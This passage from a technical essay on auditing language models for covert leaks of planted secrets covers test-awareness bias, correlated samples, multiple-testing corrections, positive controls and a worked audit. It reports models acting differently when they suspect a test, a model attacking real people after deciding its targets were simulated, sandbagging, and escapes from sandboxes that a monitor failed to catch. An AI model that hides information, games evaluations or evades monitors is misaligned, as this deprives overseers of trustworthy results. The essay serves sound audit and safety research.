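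Suppose the same rate holds in a leak audit of 1,000 runs, and the secret leaks in none of them. Normally, the auditor could rule out a leak rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model withholds the secret whenever it considers that it might be in a test, only about 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and zero leaks in 40 runs rules out only rates above 7.2%. Those 40 runs may also be unusual, for instance because their tasks were very short.

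The auditor also cannot count on the model to say when it suspects a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes awareness of evaluation as significant and not always verbalised. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge score them. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a null result for that effect.

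A model's suspicion that it is being tested is most misleading when it is more common in tests than in real use. If the model were equally suspicious of real customers and reacted in the same way, the null result would carry over to real use. The auditor can therefore plant secrets in copies of real requests and check whether the model can tell the copies from the originals. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, when they tested whether models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI laboratory. They also measured how well the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. The auditor can also suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and see whether the leak estimate rises. Suppression may change other behaviour too, so a rise would be easier to interpret if suppressing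 unrelated representations did not also raise the estimate.

Sometimes an auditor should draw no conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

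Positive results are more reliable than negative ones when a model may suspect it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Similarly, if a decoder recovers a planted secret from a model's answers, the model is able to leak it, whatever it believed about the test, though the leak rate in real use may differ.

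### Fifty answers from one conversation

Answers from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of answers from separate conversations. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for the effective sample size:

effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. Suppose an auditor collects 50 answers from each of 20 conversations, or 1,000 in all. If ρ is 0.3, these carry about as much information as 64 independent answers. Collecting more answers from the same 20 conversations would hardly help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 67.

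Treating answers from the same conversation as independent can make a test report a leak where there is none. Suppose half of the 20 conversations contain the secret bit 0 and half contain 1. The model's answers don't depend on the bit, but in each conversation it picks "begin" or "start" at random and uses that word throughout. A G-test that treats the 1,000 answers as independent will raise a false alarm unless "begin" is equally common in both groups of conversations, so its false-alarm rate is 82% instead of 5%.

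The auditor should shuffle the secrets among whole conversations, because shuffling individual answers breaks up the conversations and makes chance differences look smaller than they are. The auditor should also keep each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a decoder can use the topic to identify the conversation and its secret, and may score 100% without any leak. The simplest solution is to start a new conversation for every secret.

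### Searching 10,000 features

An auditor who does not know where a model might encode a secret may test thousands of internal features. If none of 10,000 features depends on the secret, tests at the 5% level will still produce about 500 false alarms.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. A feature is then flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however the features are related. A permutation test needs at least 199,999 shuffles to reach such a p-value. The number of runs grows less sharply, from 570 to about 2,100 for 80% power when the balanced secret bit and word share 0.01 bits.

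Fewer shuffles are enough if the auditor compares the real estimates with the largest estimate from each shuffle. After each of 999 shuffles, the auditor estimates the mutual information for all 10,000 features and keeps only the largest value. A real estimate that would rank in the top 50 among these maxima is significant at the 5% level, even after allowing for the number of features tested. This works best if the features have similar numbers of possible values. Otherwise, most of the maxima will come from the features with the largest upward bias, and the auditor will miss real leaks in the others.

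An auditor who only wants leads can use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which allows some false alarms. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/10,000, and reports the top k features. On average, no more than 5% of reported features are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which features to study next, but too high for an accusation that depends on one of them.

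Corrections for multiple testing cover only the tests the auditor counts, and it is easy to forget the layers, decoders and groupings that someone tried and abandoned. Held-out confirmation avoids this problem. The auditor searches one set of runs in any way, picks one feature, and tests only that feature on new runs. Among 10,000 independent yes-or-no features unrelated to a secret bit, the highest estimate from 1,000 runs is typically about 0.011 bits, 16 times the average bias. In 1,000 new runs, the estimate for that same feature will be about 0.0007 bits on average.

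False alarms also matter when a developer monitors a model's features during training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracked features related to chosen concepts, such as deception, and flagged any transcript in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. At that threshold, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 100 independent features, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one flag. Anthropic grouped the flagged transcripts, discarded groups with harmless explanations, such as a model reading about deception, and reviewed the most concerning ones by hand. This process can find real cases, but it can't show that there are no others.

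### Planting a channel of known size

A *positive control* checks whether an audit can find a hidden channel that is present. The auditor plants a channel of known size, runs the whole procedure on it, and repeats this with smaller and smaller channels. The procedure's detection limit is the smallest channel it finds reliably. If it finds a channel in all 20 trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that its detection rate for that channel is at least 86%.

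The control has to go through every step the real data do, including any search for a decoder. If the auditor gives the decoder the code's location, the control tests only the final calculation.

AISI similarly tested one of its monitors, which detects cheating in capability tests, by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it misses. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. In December 2025, AISI also published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance.

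A detection limit measured on a planted channel applies only to similar channels. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view, thinks auditors can usually find planted hidden goals today if the model is aware of having them, but that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is to come. Similarly, a synonym code that an auditor wrote in an afternoon may be much easier to find than one a model developed in training, so the controls should include some codes that the auditor expects to miss.

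### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company's customer-service assistant sees each customer's risk category, which has 256 possible values, and must not reveal it. An auditor could test this with planted 8-bit secrets:

1. Before any runs, write down the prompts to use, the statistic and the threshold.
2. Take 4,000 of last month's requests, each from a different customer. Replace the risk category in each with eight fair coin tosses, and run every request in a new conversation. Lock away 2,000 of the replies.
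3. On the other 2,000, try 40 decoders that read a reply and guess each bit of the secret. Choose the best one and freeze it.
4. For the positive control, draw new secrets and have a program edit copies of all the replies so that one choice between synonyms matches the secret's first bit at a set rate. Repeat the search for a decoder and the held-out test 20 times at each rate. This reuses the existing replies, so it needs no more runs of the assistant.
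5. Apply the frozen decoder to the 2,000 locked replies, once, and count how many of the 16,000 bits it guesses correctly.
6. Shuffle the secrets among those replies 999 times and count again each time.

With no leak, the shuffled counts should average about 8,000, with a standard deviation of about 63. A very different average would suggest a programming mistake. Suppose the control succeeds in all 20 trials when the synonym matches 75% of the time (0.19 bits per reply), but in only 11 of 20 when it matches 65% of the time (0.07 bits), because the search often fails to learn the weaker code.

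Now suppose the decoder guesses 8,960 bits correctly, or 56%, and no shuffle does as well. The p-value is then 0.001. To bound the leak, the auditor should treat each reply as one sample, because correct guesses may cluster in the same replies. If the number of correct guesses per reply has a standard deviation of 1.5, the true rate is at least 55.3%, at 95% confidence. By Fano's inequality, the replies then carry an average of at least 0.008 bits about each bit of the secret. The coin tosses are independent, so the auditor can add these up to get at least 0.065 bits in total. The result permits this sentence:

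> On requests like last month's, the assistant's replies depended on the planted secret (p = 0.001) and carried at least 0.06 bits about it on average (95% confidence).

The average could hide a more serious leak. If the decoder guessed one bit correctly 98% of the time and the other seven at chance, its overall rate would also be 56%, but each reply would carry at least 0.86 bits. The auditor can test each bit separately with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The audit doesn't show that the assistant leaks on purpose.

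Suppose instead that the decoder guesses 8,030 bits correctly, and about a third of the shuffles do at least as well. The auditor can then write:

One search found a synonym code carrying 0.19 bits per reply in all 20 trials. On requests like last month's, the same search found no dependence between the replies and the planted secret.

The auditor can't shorten this to "the assistant does not leak the secret", because last month's requests may not have contained a trigger and the assistant may use a code unlike the planted one. The auditor should also publish the number of runs in which the assistant mentioned a possible test, and separate results for the remaining runs.

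### What laboratories and institutes report

Published evaluations mostly report success rates. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated its paraphrase test for encoded reasoning, using 9,000 maths transcripts from an earlier version of the model. It compared the accuracy of copies trained on the original reasoning with that of copies trained on paraphrases, with 95% confidence intervals, and found very similar scores. It concluded that most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning is likely understandable to humans. A positive control, such as a planted code known to raise accuracy by 2 points, would show how useful a code has to be for this test to detect it.

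The same system card describes a test in which a model has to keep a password secret, even in its reasoning, while another AI agent tries to extract it. Anthropic ran 50 separate investigations per model and plotted the share in which the password was still secret after each turn. Investigations are the right unit to count, rather than turns, but 50 is a small sample. Even a model that kept the password secret in all 50 could have a true failure rate as high as 5.8%.

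Success rates also depend on which runs the evaluator counts. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated *sandboxes*, which restrict what a model can access, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, succeeded in 45% of its attempts at the weakest sandbox, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more relevant if someone finds a way to prevent refusals.

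OpenAI has a set of tests for how well a monitor can oversee a model and plans to include the results in future model cards, according to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. The paper that introduced the tests, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions. This is similar to usable information, since it depends on what a reader can work out from the text.

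Broader safety claims are judgements of likelihood based on many tests. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It notes, among other limitations, that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

None of these results is measured in bits, and the safety claims do not rely on estimates of mutual information or total correlation. The closest link between such measures and a government evaluator is the steganographic gap, which Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues developed with a co-author from AISI. But it is a research proposal, and they tested it mostly on codes they had planted themselves. An information measure could still complement the password test, which counts a secret as safe until the model mentions it and would therefore miss leaks through suppression like those Fairoze and colleagues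 found.
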